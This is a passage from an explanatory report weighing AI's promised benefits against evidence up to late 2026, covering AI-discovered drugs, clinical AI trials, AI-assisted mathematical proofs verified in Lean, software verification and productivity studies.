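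Chemists can also now design candidate drugs far faster than they can make them. The Next Web's *AI can screen 15 million molecules in a day* (2026) describes a team at the drug company Novartis that used generative AI to design 15 million possible compounds for Huntington's disease and then made about 60 of them.

### Rentosertib and the other AI-found drugs

The most advanced test of the promise is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used its own specialised AI to choose the target, a protein named TNIK, and to design the molecule. The company says this took about 18 months, which is very fast.

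In the Phase 2a trial, published in Nature Medicine (Xu et al., 2025), 71 patients in China took either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Lung capacity, measured as the air a patient can forcibly breathe out, rose by an average of 98.4 ml among the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml among the 17 on placebo. Patients with this disease normally lose capacity, so a rise is striking. But the groups were small, and the trial was mainly designed to test safety. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the highest dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. Some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

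Insilico dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026 and says the trial is the first Phase 3 test of a drug discovered with generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years, in 2029 or 2030, if all goes well. Phase 1 testing began in early 2022, so human testing and review would take about eight years. That is about as long as for other drugs, although the discovery was unusually quick.

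Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase 1, far above the industry average, but only about 40% of a sample of ten had passed Phase 2. If AI-discovered drugs then did as well as others in Phase 3 and review, about 17% of those entering trials would reach patients, against 6.7% for drugs now. With so small a sample, though, the true Phase 2 rate could easily be no better than the ordinary 28%, and passing Phase 1 shows mainly that a drug is tolerable.

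As of August 2026, no drug that its makers label as AI-discovered had reached the market, according to Transformer. It isn't always clear which drugs the label fits. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib succeeded in two Phase 3 trials in late 2025, and its original developers found it with software that simulates the physics of how molecules bind, which some people count as AI and others don't.

Several drug companies built around AI have struggled. Fortune (2025) reported that none of the compounds Recursion found with AI had reached the market, and that the company had shelved several drugs. A spokesperson called the decision "data-driven" and a planned result of a merger. BenevolentAI, another pioneer, left the Amsterdam stock exchange. Most new drug companies fail with or without AI, so this is weak evidence against the technology, but investors who expected quick approvals have not seen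 them.

### What the drug companies say

Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, has dismissed promises of AI cures as "complete BS". Several news reports present this as a reply to Amodei. Mint, however, reports that Leiden was recalling a conversation with a technology leader, whom it doesn't name, who had claimed that AI would cure 90% of human disease in seven years, which is a bolder claim than Amodei's.

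Leiden's evidence, as NDTV reports it, is that Vertex tried about 50 AI companies on 10,000 compounds and none produced a working drug on its own. "On its own" is a demanding standard, since a tool that helps chemists find a drug would not meet it. NDTV also doesn't report when Vertex ran the tests, and results from tools a few years old would tell us little about the models of late 2026.

Dave Ricks, who runs Eli Lilly, replied to Amodei's video that cures within a decade would be amazing but are "not likely", according to Kalinic. Ricks called randomised trials in people "the long pole in the tent", meaning the part that takes longest. He is not hostile to AI, as Lilly gives its staff access to Claude. After Anthropic announced a drug programme, Noam Solomon, who founded the biotechnology company Immunai, told Calcalist that drug discovery is the "lighter" problem. He said Anthropic lacks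 the data for the harder one, getting drugs through trials.

Trial durations are public, so the drug companies' main point doesn't depend on trusting them. They have reasons to play down a newcomer, just as Anthropic has reasons to promote itself. Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, largely agrees with the drug companies. In Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, he says the final test in biology will remain "real lab work" for a while, and that using AI to automate that work is at a very early stage.

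### Better care with existing medicines

Elon Musk has promised that AI will give everyone medical care as good as the US president's, according to NDTV. That wouldn't require new drugs, and researchers have already tested parts of it.

Chatbots that patients use alone have done worse than their exam results would suggest. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants could consult one of three general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used whatever they normally would. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than the people without them. Participants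 left out important details and often ignored a correct suggestion.

Newer models are much stronger and may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues found a lack of benefit from health chatbots, which is a milder problem than The Next Web suggests by calling them "a documented hazard".

The results are better when a clinician is in charge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some of the clinicians had a tool built on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, which checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI helped run the study, so an independent replication would be useful. Patients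 in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better afterwards, but many people at such clinics recover anyway, so detecting a difference in their health would take a very large study.

The strongest evidence comes from a specialised system for breast screening. In Sweden two radiologists normally read each breast scan. In the MASAI trial, which involved more than 105,000 women, an AI sorted half of the women's scans by risk, and one radiologist read the low-risk scans while two read the rest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that this found 29% more cancers and cut the number of readings by 44%. Finding more cancers isn't always better, since some cancers found early would never have caused harm. So the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which radiologists may have missed. A 2026 follow-up in The Lancet reported 1.55 of these per 1,000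 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the AI group did noticeably worse.

A pilot in Utah lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026. The system can prescribe only for acne, and only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

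Staged supervision makes sense for acne because mistakes usually just irritate the skin. But 500 patients are too few to establish a very low error rate. Even if doctors found no mistakes, the true rate could still be 0.6%. That may be tolerable for a face cream but not for a blood thinner, where the wrong dose can cause a fatal bleed.

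## Which promised gains in science and software have arrived?

AI has gone furthest beyond the lists in mathematics. IBM and Google Cloud promised faster research and help with coding. In 2026 AI settled questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades, and one that had been open for 167 years. Amodei's 2024 definition of powerful AI included proving unsolved theorems, and current models meet that part of it. If a computer can check a proof, a mathematician can find out within days whether it is right, while a drug company has to wait years for patients' results.

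### What the 2026 proofs settle

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, such as 7 and 11, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Primes seem to turn up at random, but in 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked their distribution to the points where a function called zeta equals zero. He proposed that all of these points, apart from some simple exceptions, lie on one straight line. If so, a standard formula always gives a close estimate of how many primes lie below a given number, without listing them. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The hypothesis implies that the formula's estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million, or 0.003%, and the actual error is about 38,000. A computer can check individual cases like this one, but showing that the error stays within the limit for every number requires a proof.

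Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 after about six weeks of work with Claude. According to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, he chose which avenues to pursue and Claude developed the arguments, far surpassing him in the final stages. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Mathematicians had already published "reams" of results that assume the hypothesis is true (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*), and Alpöge's proof turns those into theorems.

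On 4 December OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture concerns the four-dimensional sphere, which is like the surface of a ball but with four dimensions instead of two. Two spaces have the same topology if their points can be matched one to one without tearing either space. They are smoothly the same if some such matching also has no kinks in either direction. The function y = x³ meets only the first condition, because it pairs each number with exactly one number and never jumps, but its reverse, the cube root, rises vertically at zero.

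The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. OpenAI's model constructed spaces with this topology that cannot be matched to the sphere without a kink, and one such space is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the computer-checked theorem covers only the existence of one counterexample, while the papers construct infinitely many.

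Ten days earlier OpenAI had released solutions to two problems in linear programming, the mathematics of getting the best result within fixed limits. A bakery deciding how much bread and cake to make from its flour and oven time has a small linear programming problem, and airlines and factories have enormous ones. Sophie Huiberts, who studies these methods at the French research organisation CNRS, called the two questions the big open problems in optimisation in her November post *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

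One solution is a new algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many quantities and limits the problem has. Earlier algorithms with guaranteed efficiency could need more steps when the input numbers had more digits, so a bakery that weighed its flour to the gram might wait longer than one that rounded to the kilogram.

The other solution is a disproof. The bakery's possible plans form a shape with flat sides, and the best plan is at one of its corners. The simplex method, a standard way to find that corner, moves along the edges from corner to corner. Warren Hirsch guessed that a short path connects any two corners, and he gave a formula for its maximum length. Epoch AI's *The Hirsch Conjecture in Dimension 4* describes how Francisco Santos disproved that formula in 2012 with a shape in 43 dimensions. OpenAI's model disproved the weaker claim that the shortest path is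 never much longer than the formula allowed. Therefore, no version of the simplex method can be fast on every problem.

### How Lean confirms a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models write mathematical statements and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms of mathematics or from something already proved. To prove that two even numbers add up to an even number, the code writes them as 2m and 2n and concludes that their sum is 2(m + n). The kernel accepts this only if the code also supplies the rule that turns 2m + 2n into 2(m + n). A human reader would skip that step without noticing, and readers can miss serious errors in the steps they skip.

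The kernel could have a bug, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages, which are unlikely to all share the same bug (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). A valid proof could also prove the wrong statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the version in Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib announced the day after the release that the proof was correct.

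The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read, and Alpöge admitted that he didn't understand all of it. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that within five days Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, had cut it to 76,000 lines, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the basic argument in 15 steps.

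Lean doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough* that the model had only found solutions already in print. The man who runs the Erdős problems website had listed them as open because he didn't know of those papers. Lean would have accepted a formal proof of each solution, but Weil's claim would still have been wrong.

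### Why many attempts make up for low reliability

In July 2026 Alpöge posted a 216-character counterexample that Claude had found to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when certain equations can be reversed. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, told New Scientist that this was one of those problems that are very hard to solve but whose solutions are relatively easy to check (quoted in Lidovky.cz, *Jazykový model vyvrátil desítky let starou matematickou doměnku*).

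When a computer can quickly check an AI system's answers, the system can try many times and discard the failures. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of producing a valid proof on each attempt. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the model finds at least one valid proof about 99% of the time. On average, it needs 20 attempts to find one. A mathematician using Lean, which checks proofs automatically, never has to look at the failures, so the model can be useful even though a bookkeeper with the same error rate would not be.

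The check has to be accurate as well as easy. In 100 attempts, this model produces about five valid proofs and 95 faulty ones. If a human referee accepted one in 20 of the faulty proofs, about five would be accepted, and about half of all accepted proofs would be wrong.

Open problems in mathematics have become cheap to attempt, and proofs have become faster to check. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the computing needed to find solutions to ten open problems would have cost a customer roughly $2,000, or $200 each. Writing a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it, used to be the slow part. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166-page solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI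 did it in 17 hours. Cook's estimate assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long as a page of an undergraduate textbook, which is a guess, but even if his estimate is ten times too high, people would still need 13,280 hours.

Repeated attempts help only if each one has some chance of success. In March 2026 Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician in Eindhoven, asked an AI model for a new proof of a 60-year-old conjecture about rearranging objects, and got nothing useful. A hundred attempts with that model might well have all failed. In September Claude Opus 5.5 found the core ideas of a short proof within hours, according to IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026).

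People can also improve AI's attempts. Two Microsoft researchers explored more than 100 approaches with AI agents before proving the KLS conjecture in high-dimensional geometry. They discarded the weak ideas and supplied the key step themselves. *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии* (2026) reports that agents working without people on a similar computing budget failed. Failed attempts can still be useful. Anthropic tried several times to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean before Claude managed it in 11 days, and about 7% of the finished code came from the earlier attempts (TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*).

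### Breaking a proposed encryption standard

Attacks on cryptography suit this method too, because testing an attack is usually much easier than inventing one. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from the right sender. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

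Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, cuts the number of steps needed to break it from 2^128 to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed it yet, so the attack harmed no one and may have kept a weak standard out of use.

### Proofs about software

Programmers usually test software by running it on many inputs, but this can't cover every possible case the way a formal proof can. Such proofs used to take so much work that few projects attempted one. Proving that seL4, the small core of an operating system, works correctly took 20 person-years.

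Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude and the verification company Theorem proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs use. The libraries all come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with random inputs. Claude turned the existing random tests into precise mathematical statements and proved them, writing 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, confirmed the proofs.

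Some of the bugs found along the way had escaped ordinary testing for years. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, conditions a random test would almost never reach. Claude fixed bugs like these and then wrote proofs for the corrected code.

The comparison with seL4 makes Claude's work look better than it should, because the 20 person-years spent on seL4 produced a much stronger result. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires. A typical proof in the new project shows that a test program built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The new proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of chip, in a simplified model of Linux. Google DeepMind's proof that the compiled encryption code of the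 messaging app Signal matches its specification is a fairer comparison with seL4. Gemini agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean for the main stage and flagged 1% of the code for people to review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

Somebody still has to write the specification, because a proof that a banking program never crashes doesn't show that it sends money to the right account. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part. They work for a company that sells help with this, but an Anthropic experiment supports them. Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs in which software broke one of its own rules. Its best method found 11 when it had to infer the rules from the code, and two methods found 20 and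 21 when researchers gave it the rules (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, 2026).

The test may overstate the ability of newer models, which had memorized most of the older bugs during training. But the same methods also found flaws in macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler that were previously unknown, so the models couldn't have memorized them.

### When the check is an experiment

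Suppose an AI proposes experiments instead of proofs, and each one takes two weeks, costs $10,000, and again has a 5% chance of success.

| Experiments | Chance of at least one success | Cost | Time, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $10,000 | 2 weeks |
| 10 | 40% | $100,000 | 20 weeks |
| 50 | 92% | $500,000 | Nearly 2 years |
| 100 | 99% | $1 million | Nearly 4 years |

A laboratory with more benches could run experiments in parallel, which would save time but not money. A laboratory that can afford only ten experiments would need a model with a 21% success rate to have a 90% chance of at least one success. Reliability per attempt matters much more in laboratory work than in mathematics.

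Experiments also give misleading results. If a laboratory tests 100 ideas, of which five are right, and its test detects 80% of the right ones but passes 5% of the wrong ones by chance, it gets about four real successes and five false ones. Repeating those nine experiments would remove nearly all the false successes but take more weeks and money.

Robots can make some experiments cheap enough to try many variations. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 chemical mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them over several rounds, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40%. The result covers one protein, and staff still had to handle the chemicals, but it is a measured gain from an AI that chose its own next experiments.

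Automated laboratories can also report false discoveries. A 2023 paper in Nature reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. The software that interpreted the X-ray measurements had often mistaken known compounds for new ones. Repeating the experiments would not have helped, because the software's analysis was not accurate enough.

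Kosmos, a 2025 system from the company Edison Scientific, reads papers and analyses data for hours and then writes a report. Independent scientists checked a sample of its statements for the developers and judged 79.4% accurate. That is impressive for an assistant, but a scientist can't tell in advance which statements are wrong and might spend months in the laboratory on a mistaken conclusion.

The best-known figure for AI's effect on laboratory research is unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at MIT, reported that materials scientists with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials. Prominent economists praised the paper. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

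The mathematical results have revived the hope that laboratory science will follow. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because a good test for a wedding plan is hard to write. Many experiments are definite tests, but slow and expensive ones give a model far less practice and far fewer attempts than Lean does.

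### Discoveries and what people gain from them

The Riemann proof is a discovery, but so far it has mainly benefited mathematicians. They had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so anyone with a practical use for it was already relying on it before the proof.

The results on linear programming may not change much for the airlines and factories that use it. In the abstract of her talk *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice* (2026), Huiberts points out that the simplex method is much faster than theory can explain. The shapes that make it slow are rare in real business problems, so the disproof won't slow any airline's software. An airline's customers would notice the new algorithm only if it beat existing software on the airline's own problems, and a guarantee about the number of steps doesn't establish that it would.

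Software is the closest to a benefit that ordinary people could notice. One of the bugs in the 123 libraries was in libexpat, which many programs use to read data files. A fix protects people once the makers of those programs adopt it and users install the update. Researchers could then measure the benefit by comparing break-ins through verified and unverified libraries, but the proofs are less than two months old, so it is too early to compare them.

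## Is AI raising productivity and economic growth as promised?

Productivity is how much people produce per hour of work, and over decades its growth largely determines how fast incomes can rise. Executives who promise prosperity from AI are promising faster productivity growth. Researchers have measured time savings on many individual tasks, but economists disagree about whether AI has had any visible effect on whole economies.

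### Forecasts from $7 trillion to almost nothing

In 2023 the bank Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI, which produces text, code and images, could raise world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion. It expected American productivity to grow about 1.5 percentage points a year faster for ten years, starting once most firms had adopted AI, so the forecast has no fixed date. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in the same year that 63 business uses of generative AI could be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion annually once firms adopt them. This estimate is not a forecast of growth in any one year.

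Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that the AI models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, according to the Canadian bank BMO. In early 2026 Anthropic cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, after allowing for tasks that its model Claude failed. Most private-sector economists estimate far less, 0.1 to 0.3 points, according to BMO.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, is even more pessimistic. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, which disputes his method, gives his estimate of the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) as about 0.06% a year. TFP compares output with machines and buildings as well as labour. A bakery that buys a second oven may produce more bread per hour of work without any rise in TFP, because it is using more equipment. Anthropic's 1.8 points of labour productivity included 1.1 points of TFP, about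 18 times Acemoglu's figure.

### The assumptions behind the gap

Acemoglu's calculation has three main inputs:

gain = share of tasks affected × saving on each task × labour's share of costs

Daron Acemoglu began with an estimate that AI could help with 19.9% of the work in the economy. He assumed that using it would be profitable within ten years for only 23% of that work, or 4.6% of all work. He put the saving in labour costs at 27%, the average from two studies, one of professional writing and one of customer support. Since labour makes up 57% of costs, the productivity gain is about 0.7% over ten years, close to his published figure.

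*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies the same formula to newer experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, and gets 20%. The table shows how the result changes when one input varies at a time, with labour held at 57% of costs in every row.

| Inputs | Tasks affected | Saving or gain per task | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 4.6% | 27% | 0.7% |
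| Bigger savings | 4.6% | 50% | 1.3% |
| Full adoption | 19.9% | 27% | 3.1% |
| Full adoption and bigger savings | 19.9% | 50% | 5.7% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 19.9% | 175% | 20% |

Assuming full adoption, with nothing else changed, more than quadruples Acemoglu's estimate of AI's productivity gains. His 23% adoption rate came from a study of computer vision, and AI prices have fallen a great deal since he used it, so the rate is probably too low for a ten-year forecast. But firms often take years to adopt tools that would already pay for themselves, so AI probably won't be used for all 19.9% of tasks exposed to it within a decade.

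The 175% figure is less secure because the researchers got it by extending the trend in their experiments several years into the future. It is also a rise in output per hour, which means 64% less time for the same work, and the rest of the economy doesn't speed up to match. Under the weak-links formula, with σ at one-half, the same inputs give a gain of 7.8% over ten years instead of 20%. That is about 0.75 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate and half of Goldman's.

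Acemoglu also lowered his total by leaving out gains from better science, on the grounds that they may not come within ten years. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that if large gains arrive in years 10 to 15, the estimate is misleading even though it is literally defensible. The mathematical results of 2026 strengthen this objection, though new medicines could easily take longer than Acemoglu's decade to reach patients.

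### Trials of single tasks

One of the two studies behind Acemoglu's 27% is still among the best. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let the researchers compare agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. Those with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The least experienced gained 30% to 35%, while the most skilled gained very little and sometimes gave slightly worse answers.

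*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by the economist Alex Imas, reviews more than thirty studies. Most of those that tested single tasks found gains. In three trials with nearly 5,000 programmers, those with an AI assistant completed 26% more code changes, though their code failed to build somewhat more often. Among 758 consultants, those with GPT-4 worked 25% faster on tasks that suited it but did 19 percentage points worse on a task that didn't, apparently because they trusted confident wrong answers.

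The best-known exception is METR's trial of programmers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In it, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI, and tasks took 19% longer when it was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

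The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The developers also knew their code so well that an AI assistant could help them less than it would help a newcomer. Their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is probably the more lasting result, because many larger estimates of AI's benefits rest on workers' own reports of the time they saved.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who had taken part in the first experiment, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, and the confidence interval also included zero.

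METR considers these results unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than it measured, but can't say by how much.

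Later estimates come from records of finished code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes each line is as good and as concise as before, and he notes that colleagues at METR disagree with him. Epoch AI found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor to the public code for OpenAI's Codex agent produced work that would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours unaided. AI models made those time estimates, and nobody measured whether users valued the extra code.

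### What firms and workers report

The time savings on individual tasks shrink when researchers look at whole firms. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, such as marketing and IT support, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. At firms that provided a chatbot and training, 93% of workers had used AI at work and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%.

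If people saved an hour a day, they must have spent it on something their pay didn't reflect. Some took on new tasks, such as checking AI's output, and others may have taken more breaks. Danish pay agreements might also be slow to reward higher output, so unchanged earnings don't prove unchanged productivity. The records end in December 2024, before agents that could do hours of work were common.

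Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 70% of the firms had adopted AI, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, but nine in ten executives said it had not changed employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a point a year. That is higher than most private-sector forecasts but less than half of Anthropic's.

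Firms that have "adopted" AI may use it very little. The executives who used AI themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week. Adoption figures also vary across surveys. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau's survey, while 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work.

Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found in records from the payroll company ADP that, by September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to other jobs. Experienced workers in the same jobs were barely affected. Other researchers found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations had begun to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson's group later reported that, after controlling for conditions at each firm, the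 effect it had found becomes statistically clear only from 2024. Both findings could be correct if a hiring slump came first and AI then made it worse.

### Customer service, finance and manufacturing

IBM's list of AGI applications includes all three of these sectors, and customer service has the clearest evidence. An assistant that helps agents resolve 15% more problems per hour would let a call centre handle the same calls with 13% fewer people. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

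The decline isn't universal. The Philippine industry association told The Straits Times that its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Companies can offer more support when it costs less, and work can also move from expensive countries to cheaper ones even as total employment falls.

Executives report larger productivity gains from AI in finance and high-skill services than in other sectors, but the gains are still small. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 American executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). The answers implied that AI had raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives expected a gain of more than 2% in finance and high-skill services in 2026. The gains they perceived were much larger than those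 the researchers could calculate from revenue. The developers in METR's study similarly overestimated AI's effect on their speed.

American financial firms have cut 129,000 jobs since May 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*. Manufacturers have added 117,000 since December 2025. The figures don't record the causes. Interest rates, trade policy and demand for chips could all matter more than AI. Some of the new factory jobs are in firms that make electronic components for data centres and other customers.

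US manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 3.6% for US business as a whole. This gap is roughly what one would expect, because language models help office work more than factory work. But the weak growth in manufacturing is a poor match for vendors' lists, which include less downtime and waste among the benefits of AGI.

Some of the gains in finance and manufacturing come from specialised AI much older than ChatGPT. Banks have used neural networks to flag suspicious card payments since the early 1990s, and factories were already predicting machine failures from vibration sensors when IBM presented this as a future use of AGI. A survey of more than 12,000 European firms found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average. The survey ran from 2019 to 2024, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so some of that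 gain almost certainly comes from older tools.

A study of American firms using data up to 2018 found that firms that hired more AI specialists grew faster. A typical increase in AI hiring went with about 20% more sales over eight years. The extra growth came from new products, and sales per worker did not improve. The study is good evidence that AI has helped companies expand, but it doesn't support the claim that a chatbot will make their staff more productive.

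### Layoffs and construction jobs

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly 0.3% of the approximately 1.6 million people American employers lay off or dismiss each month.

The true number could be higher or lower. The economist Ilian Mihov told the Chinese business newspaper Yicai that some technology companies were using AI as an excuse for having hired too many people during the pandemic (冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). But the count leaves out companies that stop hiring graduates, and the ADP records suggest that much of the effect lies there.

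Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction has lifted employment by 319,000 jobs above trend. AI may therefore have created more American jobs than companies say it has destroyed, but the people hired, such as electricians, are rarely the people laid off, such as copywriters, and the construction jobs last only until the work is finished. These jobs also result from spending on AI, so they would exist for a while even if AI turned out to be useless.

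### What the national figures show

The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports official data showing that American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The Commerce Department has since raised its estimate of economic growth in that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026). The productivity figure will probably rise as a result.

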